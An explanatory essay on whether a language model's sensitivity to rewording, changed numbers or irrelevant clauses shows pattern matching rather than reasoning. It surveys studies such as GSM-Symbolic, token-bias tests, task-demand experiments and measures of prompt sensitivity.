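# Can prompt sensitivity distinguish reasoning from pattern matching in language models?

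## The question and its terms

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers or scores change when the text of the request changes. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each time computing what is likely to come next. These models now solve research problems in mathematics, yet a model that solves a school problem will sometimes get it wrong when someone rewords it, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant detail. Many researchers have taken these failures as proof that the models match patterns and do not reason, but people's answers also change with wording, so it is less clear what the failures prove.

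The answer affects how far people can trust these systems and how closely they need to supervise them, as Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) points out in introducing an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell complains that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. Rewording a question is one of the easier methods to use, since it requires no access to the model's internals.

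### Four ways to change a prompt

A prompt is the text that a model receives. Here is one short arithmetic problem in five forms.

| Form | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya buys 3 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. She gives 6 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have now? | 30 |
| Reworded | Maya bought 3 boxes with 12 pencils in each, then gave her brother 6 of the pencils. How many does that leave her? | 30 |
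| New names and numbers | Tariq buys 4 trays of eggs. Each tray holds 15 eggs. He gives 8 eggs to his neighbour. How many eggs does he have now? | 52 |
| Irrelevant clause | Maya buys 3 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils, and 5 of the pencils are a little shorter than the rest. She gives 6 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have now? | 30 |
| Edited | Maya buys 3 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. She gets 6 pencils from her brother. How many pencils does she have now? | 42 |

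The second form is a *meaning-preserving change*, which alters a question's wording, format or spelling without changing its meaning or correct answer. These changes can be very small. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, turned "All roses are flowers" into "Roses are flowers" and replaced "some" with "a subset of". One of the changes in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) replaces "Is it true that" with "Does it follow that" at the start of the question.

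Tariq's eggs are an example of a *structure-preserving change*, which gives a problem new names, objects or numbers but keeps the steps that solve it. The correct answer may change. Here it goes from 30 to 52, though the method is still to multiply and then subtract. Jiang and colleagues changed a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of twenty-five horses in as few races as possible into one about thirty-six bunnies. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned grade-school problems into templates and used a program to fill in new names and numbers. They kept the new numbers close to the old range because larger numbers might make the arithmetic harder.

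The short pencils are an *irrelevant addition*, extra text that should not affect the answer. They imitate a problem that Mirzadeh and colleagues made famous, in which a boy named Oliver picks kiwis over three days and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. A kiwi's size doesn't change how many there are, but two of the models whose answers the paper prints subtracted the five smaller ones.

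In the last form, a few changed words turn a subtraction into an addition. This is an *answer-changing edit*, a small edit that changes the correct answer. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made edits of this kind to popular riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. In the edited version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the riddle no longer contains a trick.

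A model that still brings up the horse's name in the Monday version has responded too little to the change, whereas with the other changes a model fails by responding to something it should have ignored. Low prompt sensitivity is therefore not good in itself. An answer should change when the structure of the problem changes and otherwise stay the same, and a test of only one of these requirements can overrate a model that fails the other. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested both in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. For each of their everyday scenarios, they wrote three variants that change the correct answer (a painting north of a man named Ali becomes a painting south of Ali) and three that don't (the painting becomes a mountain).

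### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, processes text. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words; one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. A series of layers then adjusts each vector using the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" appears earlier. A final step converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation to get the next one.

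So every word of the prompt enters the calculation. The model isn't designed to extract "3 × 12 − 6" from the story about Maya first and then discard the story, although training may produce something that works roughly that way. A pocket calculator is different. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) observe in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* that a calculator that can add 3 and 5 can also add 5 and 3, because its procedure doesn't depend on which values it is adding. When a problem is reworded, a language model receives different tokens and computes different probabilities. The right answer often remains the most probable one, but not always.

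Chance comes in when the software picks a token. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the probability of picking that token is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where the temperature *T* is a setting that the user or developer chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a higher one spreads it out. Under greedy decoding, which Mirzadeh and colleagues used, the software always takes the most probable token. Fascendini and colleagues left the temperature at 1 and put each riddle to each model ten times. At that setting a model can give two different answers to the very same prompt, so a single changed answer after a rewording says little about the rewording. A small difference can also grow. Many current models write out a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer,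 and each token of that text becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it.

### What counts as reasoning

In this dispute, reasoning means reaching an answer by steps that follow the structure of the problem and carry over to new content. Pattern matching means reaching an answer from the problem's resemblance to earlier examples, so that surface content affects the result. A model could correctly answer 30 to the problem about Maya's pencils either by tracking what happens to the quantity or by subtracting because problems in which somebody gives something to a brother usually end in a subtraction. The distinction is clear enough for a pencil problem, but researchers who try to make it exact arrive at different definitions.

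Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the process by which an agent, human or machine, uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. The novelty requirement excludes a solver that has memorized the solution or copies steps it has seen before. They describe pattern matching as a search for the closest material in the training data. They accept that models can match fairly abstract patterns, including patterns of reasoning steps, but hold that this falls short of formal reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* uses a more lenient, everyday definition, in which reasoning means arriving at a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that logically follow from one another. A student who correctly works through a familiar proof is reasoning by this definition, but perhaps not by the stricter one. The stricter definition is also harder to apply, because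 outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained and so cannot easily tell which goals are novel.

A second approach looks at how a system represents a problem. Cognitive scientists speak of *role-filler independence* when a system represents a relation independently of the things it relates. Studdiford and Lupyan trace the idea to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn and illustrate it with "north of". Anyone who understands that relation knows that if a landmark is north of Ali, then Ali is south of the landmark, whether the landmark is Chicago or a painting. If reasoning requires such representations, sensitivity to content is a sign that the system lacks them or is not using them.

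Studdiford and Lupyan describe this standard but do not accept it as an account of how people think. They propose that pattern matching is how neural networks, including brains, solve problems. In their view, reasoning means relating an input to stored patterns at many levels of abstraction, with the whole system settling on a response. Such a system would show only partial role-filler independence. "Chicago is north of Ali" calls up an outdoor scene in which compass directions are fixed, while a painting calls up a museum, where people rarely think in compass directions. The supposedly irrelevant noun supplies context that can help or mislead.

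Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced most of the content words in English passages with invented strings and asked models to translate the result. Models that were given the surrounding paragraph, also in nonsense words, rendered "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, had "a second chair". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas attribute this to the patterns that make up language, which range from specific ones, like the idiom "kick the bucket", to very general ones, like the template behind "Lisa bought Mary a book". Several patterns together, they argue, leave few possible meanings. The translations are striking, but they are illustrations, and the paper appeared before the full empirical results. The translations show that pattern matching can do more than look up a stored sentence, but not whether it can carry out a long calculation. Lupyan and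 Agüera y Arcas suggest that people manage mathematics with the help of notation, diagrams and other external tools.

A sceptic can accept most of this and draw the opposite conclusion. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, a 2025 paper, describes a model's "inference" as a purely statistical choice of the next word. The output can look like reasoning because the training text is full of human reasoning. For example, a model given the word "smoke" often produces "fire" because the two words often appear together as effect and cause. On this view, occasionally outscoring people on a reasoning test is weak evidence that a model reasons.

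Part of the disagreement is over what "pattern matching" means. If patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, then nearly everything a model does is pattern matching, as *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) concedes, and the useful question becomes which kinds of patterns a model has learned. The same paper doubts that human learning has a sharp boundary between pattern matching and abstraction, so reasoning and pattern matching may be two ends of a range. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a prominent critic of claims about AI reasoning, told Quanta Magazine that models sit "somewhere in the middle", closer to pattern matching.

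A model may also use both reasoning and pattern matching. Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. They took a head's activity from an altered prompt and inserted it while the model processed the original. Some heads affected the answer mainly when the alteration changed the relation (north or south), and others mainly when it changed the content (painting or mountain). If such a model answers wrongly after a noun is changed, the error may show that content-sensitive heads had more influence on that answer, but not that the model lacks relation-sensitive heads.

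### The inference in three steps

The argument from prompt sensitivity to pattern matching has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system reached its answers by reasoning, those answers would not depend on irrelevant features of the wording.
2. This model's answers do depend on irrelevant features of the wording.
3. So this model is not reasoning.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if both premises are. "Wording" here includes names, numbers and added details as well as phrasing. Edits that change the correct answer need a reversed version of the argument, in which a reasoner would change its answer but the model does not.

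Jiang and colleagues give the clearest statement of the first premise. A capable reasoner, they write, will consistently reach the same conclusion however one frames the task, provided that the underlying logic stays the same. They do not demand perfection. A genuine reasoner may slip, but its slips should fall at random and not favour one version of a problem. That turns the premise into something they can test. Let π<sub>12</sub> be the probability that a model solves the original and fails the altered version, and π<sub>21</sub> the probability of the reverse. For a genuine reasoner the two should be equal, and this is the null hypothesis. With *n*<sub>12</sub> and *n*<sub>21</sub> as the observed counts, the test statistic is

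*z* = (*n*<sub>21</sub> − *n*<sub>12</sub>) / √(*n*<sub>21</sub> + *n*<sub>12</sub>).

Suppose a model solves only the original in 15 pairs and only the altered version in 5. Then *z* is −10/√20, or about −2.2, so we can reject equality at the usual 5 percent level. Jiang and colleagues call such a predictable shift "token bias". The test shows that the alteration made a difference. The inference from this to "this is not a genuine reasoner" depends entirely on the first premise, and more trials cannot strengthen that inference.

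To support that premise, Jiang and colleagues appeal to the principle of invariance from rational choice theory, which they take from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Under this principle, equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead a rational agent to the same preference. This is a standard for ideal agents, and Tversky and Kahneman are best known for showing how regularly people violate it. Mirzadeh and colleagues make a similar argument about real people when they write that a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding would not show so much variation when only the names change. Settling that claim would require tests on schoolchildren.

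Jiang and colleagues state in their subtitle that language models "are not yet genuine reasoners". Mirzadeh and colleagues are more tentative. After finding that scores fell with new numbers and with irrelevant clauses, they hypothesized that current models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and concluded that what the models do "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching". Fascendini and colleagues lean the same way on newer models, but even more cautiously, suggesting that high scores on genuine riddles may reflect retrieval from memory. They ran none of their nine models in an extended-reasoning mode, so their result does not cover models that write out intermediate steps at length.

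Studdiford and Lupyan reject the first premise. The people in their study also gave different answers when only an irrelevant noun changed, so by the same standard people don't "really reason" either. Keller and Eisenmann object to the all-or-nothing conclusion. They argue that anyone who infers from selected failures that a model lacks an ability altogether must assume that the ability is either fully present or absent, and they cite evidence that cognitive abilities vary by degree, among people as well.

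The second premise is about particular models, so it can go out of date. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that earlier sceptical results from Apple were "wrong" and reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models. The article's main Apple example is a 2025 study of increasingly complex puzzles, not of rewording. Bubeck also has an obvious interest in the outcome. But the researchers the magazine interviewed, including critics, accepted that failures in smaller or older models may not carry over to the newest ones.

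## When a change in score is evidence about reasoning

Suppose a current model solves the problem about Maya's pencils but gets it wrong when the text also mentions that 5 of the pencils are a little shorter. The second premise is then true of this model, and the argument rests on the first premise, that a reasoner's answers would not depend on irrelevant features of the wording.

### How the inference can go wrong

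Taken literally, the premise that a reasoner's answers don't depend on irrelevant features is false. Someone who knows how to multiply and subtract can still slip, misread the question or lose track halfway through. It is more plausible that a reasoner's answers *usually* don't depend on such features, but this weaker premise supports a weaker conclusion. Reasoners will also sometimes give a wrong answer after a rewording, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often pattern matchers do.

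Steady answers don't prove reasoning either. Even if every reasoner gave steady answers, other systems could give them too. A program that always prints "30" will correctly answer every rewording of Maya's problem. Another program could store ten thousand paraphrases of the problem, each with its answer, and look up whichever one it receives. Similarly, a model rewarded in training for giving the same answer to many versions of a question could learn to ignore wording without learning to work anything out.

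In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) imagine a model that answers addition problems from a giant table of memorized sums. They deny that it is competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table. Rewording the problems would not reveal the memorization, and neither would changing the numbers if the table covered the new ones. Stable answers are therefore evidence of reasoning only if the changes go beyond what the system could have stored or learned to ignore, which outsiders can seldom check.

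### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it in practice. Speakers who know their grammar still often make false starts and change plan mid-sentence. He held that performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealized speaker, free of memory limits, distraction and errors, whether "random or characteristic".

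Jiang and colleagues excuse a reasoner's mistakes only if they fall evenly on both versions of a problem. But limits on memory cause uneven errors. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that English speakers easily follow a sentence with one short relative clause but struggle when several are nested inside one another. "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked" is grammatical, but most people have to read it twice. In a test that paired plain sentences with nested ones, nearly all of a speaker's mistakes would fall on the nested ones, and Jiang and colleagues' statistic would be large, even though the speaker knew the grammar of both. An irrelevant clause in an arithmetic problem also gives the solver more to keep track of, so an uneven pattern of errors does not rule out reasoning.

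Firestone's main concern is image recognition, where machines make errors that look bizarre to people. One network labels a pattern of grey bars and swirls "crossword puzzle" with high confidence. But it has to choose from a fixed list of labels, which doesn't include "grey bars and swirls". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the network's labels, their choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict, so the answer format explains at least part of why the errors look bizarre.

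Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without relying on the idea of knowledge, which some readers would not apply to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student who lacks competence does well by cheating, or a well-prepared student panics and does badly.

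Psychologists who study people use the distinction both to excuse errors and to discount successes. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to discount successes. They suspect that these researchers reasonably want to avoid reading human qualities into software, but they argue that excusing human errors and not model errors, without justifying the difference, is an anthropocentric bias. In the chapter *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) describes how this might look in grammar tests, where a researcher expects near-perfect accuracy from a model before crediting it with human-like competence, while ignoring the mistakes that people make. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture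 of human ability.

Judging a model's mistake differently from a person's is sometimes justified. When an adult gets a pencil problem wrong, we have plenty of other evidence that adults can subtract. Millière notes that researchers can trace many human failures to temporary conditions and control for them in experiments. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a new model, and Millière and Rathkopf themselves warn that assumptions about how people typically operate may not hold for machines. A researcher can therefore start out less sure about the model without being biased, but it is biased to treat the model's failure as conclusive without looking for another cause.

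Millière and Rathkopf call such causes auxiliary factors and distinguish three kinds in language models. One is a task demand, a requirement of the test that is unrelated to the ability being studied. Another is a limit on computation. Their example is an experimental model that can refine its internal state for more or fewer rounds before answering. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because the "____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

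The third factor is interference between mechanisms inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small Transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. They found that a network could develop a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones, because memorized answers interfered until further training removed them. Both sides of the dispute would be partly right about such a network, since its wrong answers came from memory but it also contained a method that worked. It would be a mistake to infer from the wrong answers that the network had no general method.

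### Task demands and model size

Task demands are the easiest of these factors to manipulate without examining the model's internals. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow the idea from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test because she doesn't understand the question. They distinguish demands from difficulty, so using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the same sums into word problems changes its demands.

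They tested four abilities, each in a more demanding and a less demanding version. For two of them, the more demanding version required the model to write out the answer, while the other only required it to assign the correct option a higher probability than the alternatives. For the remaining two, the more demanding version required the model to answer a question about language, while in the other the researchers measured the probabilities the model assigned as it processed the language.

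| Ability | Higher demands | Lower demands | Does the gap depend on model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the digits that complete a matrix | Rank the correct digits above the other options | Yes (*z* = 2.63, *p* = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a sum with a tempting wrong answer | Rank the correct answer above the tempting one | No significant effect |
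| Word prediction | Answer a question about which word comes next | Assign a probability to the word straight after the passage | Yes (*t* = 7.65, *p* = 0.005) |
| Grammaticality judgment | Answer "1" or "2" when asked which sentence is more grammatical | Assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence | Yes (*z* = 2.00, *p* = 0.046) |

In a typical test item for reflective reasoning, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

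Hu and Frank ran these tests on 13 models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. The models generally did worse on the higher-demand versions. For the tests scored by accuracy, Hu and Frank measured the gap as a difference in log odds. A model with accuracy *a* has log odds of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), so a model that scores 80 percent on the easier version and 60 percent on the harder one has a gap of 1.39 − 0.41, or about 0.98. The gap tended to be larger in smaller models. The last column of the table reports the formal test of this pattern, which supported it for three of the four abilities. The Pythia models, which were trained on far less data, were an exception on several tasks, where their gaps barely changed with size.

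Training time had a similar effect. Hu and Frank tested ten training snapshots of OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction. On the lower-demand versions of the tasks, the model showed both abilities earlier in training (*p* = 0.008 and *p* < 0.0001 for the two interactions).

A large gap does not always mean a hidden ability, though. A guess between two answers is right half the time, but a guess written from scratch is almost never right. A model with no ability could therefore show a large gap on the reflective problems. The smaller models assigned slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but they assigned much more to odd answers that were neither, so this is weak evidence of reflective reasoning. The grammar test avoids the guessing problem because both versions offer two choices. However, it has the weakest of the three significant results, and the Pythia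 and OLMo models scored close to chance when asked in words.

The experiments still show that a model can fail when asked one way and succeed when asked another, so a failure alone doesn't mean the model lacks the ability. Hu and Frank changed how they asked the question and scored the response, but not the names or details of a problem, so their results don't show how much of any drop after a rewording comes from task demands. If the trend they found continues, demands this simple should matter less as models become more capable. That makes them a less convincing explanation for failures by the strongest current models, which are far more capable than those Hu and Frank tested.

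### Prompted answers and assigned probabilities

The method of reading off probabilities comes from earlier work. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates it with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word. A researcher with access to the probabilities can check this directly, or can quote the phrase in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would produce the same probabilities both ways, but a real model may not.

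Hu and Levy compared the methods in four experiments on six models: three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, to choose the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), to judge single sentences, and to compare a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. For each task, they took the direct measurement and also questioned the models with three differently worded prompts. The direct measurement nearly always gave the best result. The prompted answers correlated less with the direct measurement as the prompts and tasks moved further from next-word prediction.

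The three prompts tested the same knowledge but produced different scores. In this case of prompt sensitivity, there is also an independent measure of what the model has learned. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on such prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant linguistic knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can track a character's false beliefs. A base model that can't answer in the required format may still assign the right completion a higher probability.

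The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. In a passage that Hu and Levy quote, he writes that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". On their reading, he reasons that the model's weights and the preceding text completely determine its probabilities. A person who stumbles over a sentence can recover with more time, but more time would not change what the model computes. This argument holds for a single step of prediction, but not for a model that writes intermediate text before answering, because that text becomes part of its input. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which the same model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when researchers let it write more intermediate text.

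Direct measurement has limits too. In a small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese, Hu and Levy found that GPT-3.5 scored higher on one task when prompted to compare sentences (about 0.8) than by direct measurement (0.6), the reverse of their usual result. They suggest that the extra Chinese text in the prompts helped the model, which OpenAI had optimized for English. Direct measurement also requires access to token probabilities, which companies may not provide. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

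The method helps less with word problems. The probability that a model assigns to "30" after reading about Maya's pencils already depends on how the problem is worded, so measuring it directly avoids the demands of the answer format but doesn't remove prompt sensitivity. The method can also miss answers that a model would reach if it wrote out the steps first.

### When an excuse counts

A sceptic will object that this makes the claim of competence untestable. If researchers can attribute any failure to the format, limits on computation or an interfering mechanism, then no result could show that a model can't reason, and the claim that it can reason is uninformative.

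The solution is to accept an excuse for a failure only if it predicts when the failure will disappear. Firestone gives examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. If they know about gravity but have poor control of their hands, they should do better on a test that doesn't involve their hands, and they do. Infants look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak. If the reason is that they have the wrong vocal tract, they should be able to learn sign language. Researchers tried to teach it to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because the prediction failed, the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language became stronger.

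Firestone also describes a study in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes in a picture were the same. All nine performed at or near chance. The researchers had ruled out poor visual resolution as the cause, and the choice of labels can't explain the failure because people and networks had the same two.

Some language-model failures that look like poor reasoning disappear when the test removes another suspected cause. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. For example, a model may name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models reverse such facts without difficulty when the facts appear in the prompt, and they conclude that the problem lies in how models store facts during training.

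A case is harder to settle when the two sides disagree about what the ability includes. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models similar puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Scores fell, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a counting program. This is a legitimate excuse because it predicts that the tool will restore the scores. Lewis and Mitchell could still answer that keeping track of positions is part of solving the puzzle, and Millière and Rathkopf accept that people have to do it too. In their view, a demand is auxiliary for a given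 system if the failure arises in parts of the system that do not explain its successes, which nobody can check from the answers alone.

A prompt can also give a model too much help. In one study of grammar in deeply nested sentences, people did better than language models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The examples made the comparison fairer, but the result does not show that the models could already do the task, because a few examples may teach a method as well as explain what the tester wants.

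The same rule applies to claims of memorization. A sceptic can dismiss any success by saying that the model must have seen something similar, just as any failure can be blamed on the format. Someone who says that a model is retrieving answers should be able to name a kind of problem on which retrieval won't work and predict that the model will fail there.

### How much a drop in score should change our minds

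The strength of the evidence depends on how probable a drop in score would be under each explanation. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(drop | pattern matching) / P(drop | error-prone reasoning).

The odds are for pattern matching against reasoning, and P(drop | pattern matching) is the probability of seeing the drop if the model is a pattern matcher. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

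Suppose a pattern matcher's score would drop with probability 0.8 after a certain change, and an error-prone reasoner's score would drop with probability 0.4 because of a scoring fault, bad luck, harder numbers or an ambiguous sentence. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.4 = 2, so someone who began with even odds should, after seeing a drop, put the probability of pattern matching at two thirds. This is a modest shift, even though the pattern-matching view predicted the drop.

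Now suppose the researchers control for most of the other causes, for example by checking the scoring by hand and keeping only problems that are no harder after the change. If a drop then has probability 0.1 for the reasoner, down from 0.4, and still 0.8 for the pattern matcher, seeing one multiplies the odds of pattern matching by eight. Even odds become eight to one, or about 89 percent. Someone who started at 20 percent would end at 67 percent, compared with 33 percent after the uncontrolled test.

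The same figures give the value of a stable score, since each probability of a drop implies a probability of no drop.

| Invented case | P(drop), pattern matching | P(drop), error-prone reasoning | A drop multiplies the odds of pattern matching by | No drop multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| With control | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.22 |
| With control, but the pattern matcher has seen many paraphrases | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.78 |

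In the last row, a stable score is very weak evidence of reasoning, because a pattern matcher with that training would probably have had a stable score too.

A control helps only if it affects the two explanations differently. Making every problem very easy would reduce a reasoner's errors, but it might also lower the pattern matcher's probability of a drop from 0.8 to 0.2, leaving the ratio at 2 again. A larger sample helps rule out bad luck, but not the other causes.

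The size of a drop also matters. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was unlikely. People also read what they expect to read, which is why they overlook typos, but van Duijn and colleagues consider this gap larger than one would expect from a robust grasp of the task. In terms of the ratio, some drop is fairly probable if the model reasons but makes errors, and a very large drop is much less probable.

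Several drops in score are stronger evidence than one only if they don't share a cause. Three independent uncontrolled tests, each with a ratio of 2, would together multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, as much as the single controlled test. If all three used the same faulty scoring program, the second and third would add almost no evidence.

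## Tests that reword or reformat the same question

A faulty scoring program is a concern in studies that use only meaning-preserving changes. Researchers have reported effects of these changes ranging from less than one percentage point to 76 points. They tested different models, but much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the answers and measured the variation.

### Changes of format

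The 76-point figure comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the layout of the prompt. Researchers usually insert test questions into a template with labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". Sclar and colleagues wrote rules that generate equivalent templates by changing a label's capitalization, the punctuation after it, the spacing between the parts or the numbering of the answer options. "Passage" might become "PASSAGE", and "(A)" might become "[A]".

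They tried ten random templates on each of 53 tasks in which a model chooses from a fixed set of answers. The prompts also contained a few solved examples, which stayed the same. For each task they calculated

spread = max<sub>*i*</sub> *A<sub>i</sub>* − min<sub>*i*</sub> *A<sub>i</sub>*,

where *A<sub>i</sub>* is the model's accuracy with template *i*. The median spread was 7.5 points. On several tasks it exceeded 70, and the maximum of 76 came from LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Larger models, more solved examples and extra training on following instructions did not remove the spread.

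The choice of template could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one template, there was about a 14 percent chance that the other led by at least two points with a different template. Researchers could not solve this by agreeing on one good template, because a template that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

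Later papers often quote the 76-point figure, but it is the largest among many tasks and models, and the median is about a tenth of that.

### Measures of prompt sensitivity

The spread depends on only two of the templates and tends to grow as researchers try more of them. It can also miss a lot because it compares average scores. In this invented example, a model answers four yes-or-no questions, each worded four ways. The correct answer is always "yes".

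| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Variance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | no | yes | no | yes | 0.25 | 1 |
| D | no | no | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy or mean | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The spread is zero, yet the model changed its answer to half of the questions.

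Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a measure that would catch this. Let *p*(*c*|*x*) be the probability of answer *c* to question *x*, averaged over all the wordings, and let *C* be the number of possible answers. The sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c*|*x*) ln *p*(*c*|*x*) / ln *C*.

The score is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if its answers divide evenly among all the options. Calculating it doesn't require the correct answers, so a developer can use it on new data.

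Their second measure, consistency, compares two questions *x* and *x*′ that have the same correct answer:

consistency(*x*, *x*′) = 1 − ½ Σ<sub>*c*</sub> |*p*(*c*|*x*) − *p*(*c*|*x*′)|.

The average consistency over all pairs in the table, including each question paired with itself, is 0.625. Errica and colleagues suggest that if a model is sensitive but consistent, the rewordings are causing similar mistakes across questions, and the developer should work on the prompt. If it is inconsistent, the problem may lie in the model itself. The table shows a weakness in this advice, because questions B and C have a perfect consistency of 1 even though the wordings that work for B are exactly the ones that fail for C.

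Errica and colleagues tried the measures on four models, using 30 rewordings of each task description. On a test of whether one text follows from another, Llama-3-70B's average sensitivity fell from 0.157 with a simple prompt to 0.048 when the prompt also contained an example of each answer, and its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose from 0.57 to 0.82.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, distinguishes a global view of sensitivity, which compares the average scores of different wordings, from a local view, which follows each question across its wordings. If *s<sub>jl</sub>* is the score on question *j* in wording *l*, *s̄<sub>j</sub>* is the question's average score and *k* is the number of wordings, then

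*v<sub>j</sub>* = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*l*</sub> (*s<sub>jl</sub>* − *s̄<sub>j</sub>*)².

The *local variance* is the average of *v<sub>j</sub>* over all questions, or 0.125 in the table. Question D lowers the average because the model fails it in every wording, which gives it a variance of zero. A model that failed every question in every wording would look perfectly stable. To account for this, Sadrieh also calculates a *conditional local variance*, which includes only the questions that the model solves in at least one wording. Without question D, the average rises to 0.167.

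This problem appears in real data. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question and graded the answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.1 8B's answers received conflicting grades on 4 percent of questions and GPT-4.1's on 30 percent. But Llama was right less than 1 percent of the time and usually declined to answer, while GPT-4.1 was right 38 percent of the time.

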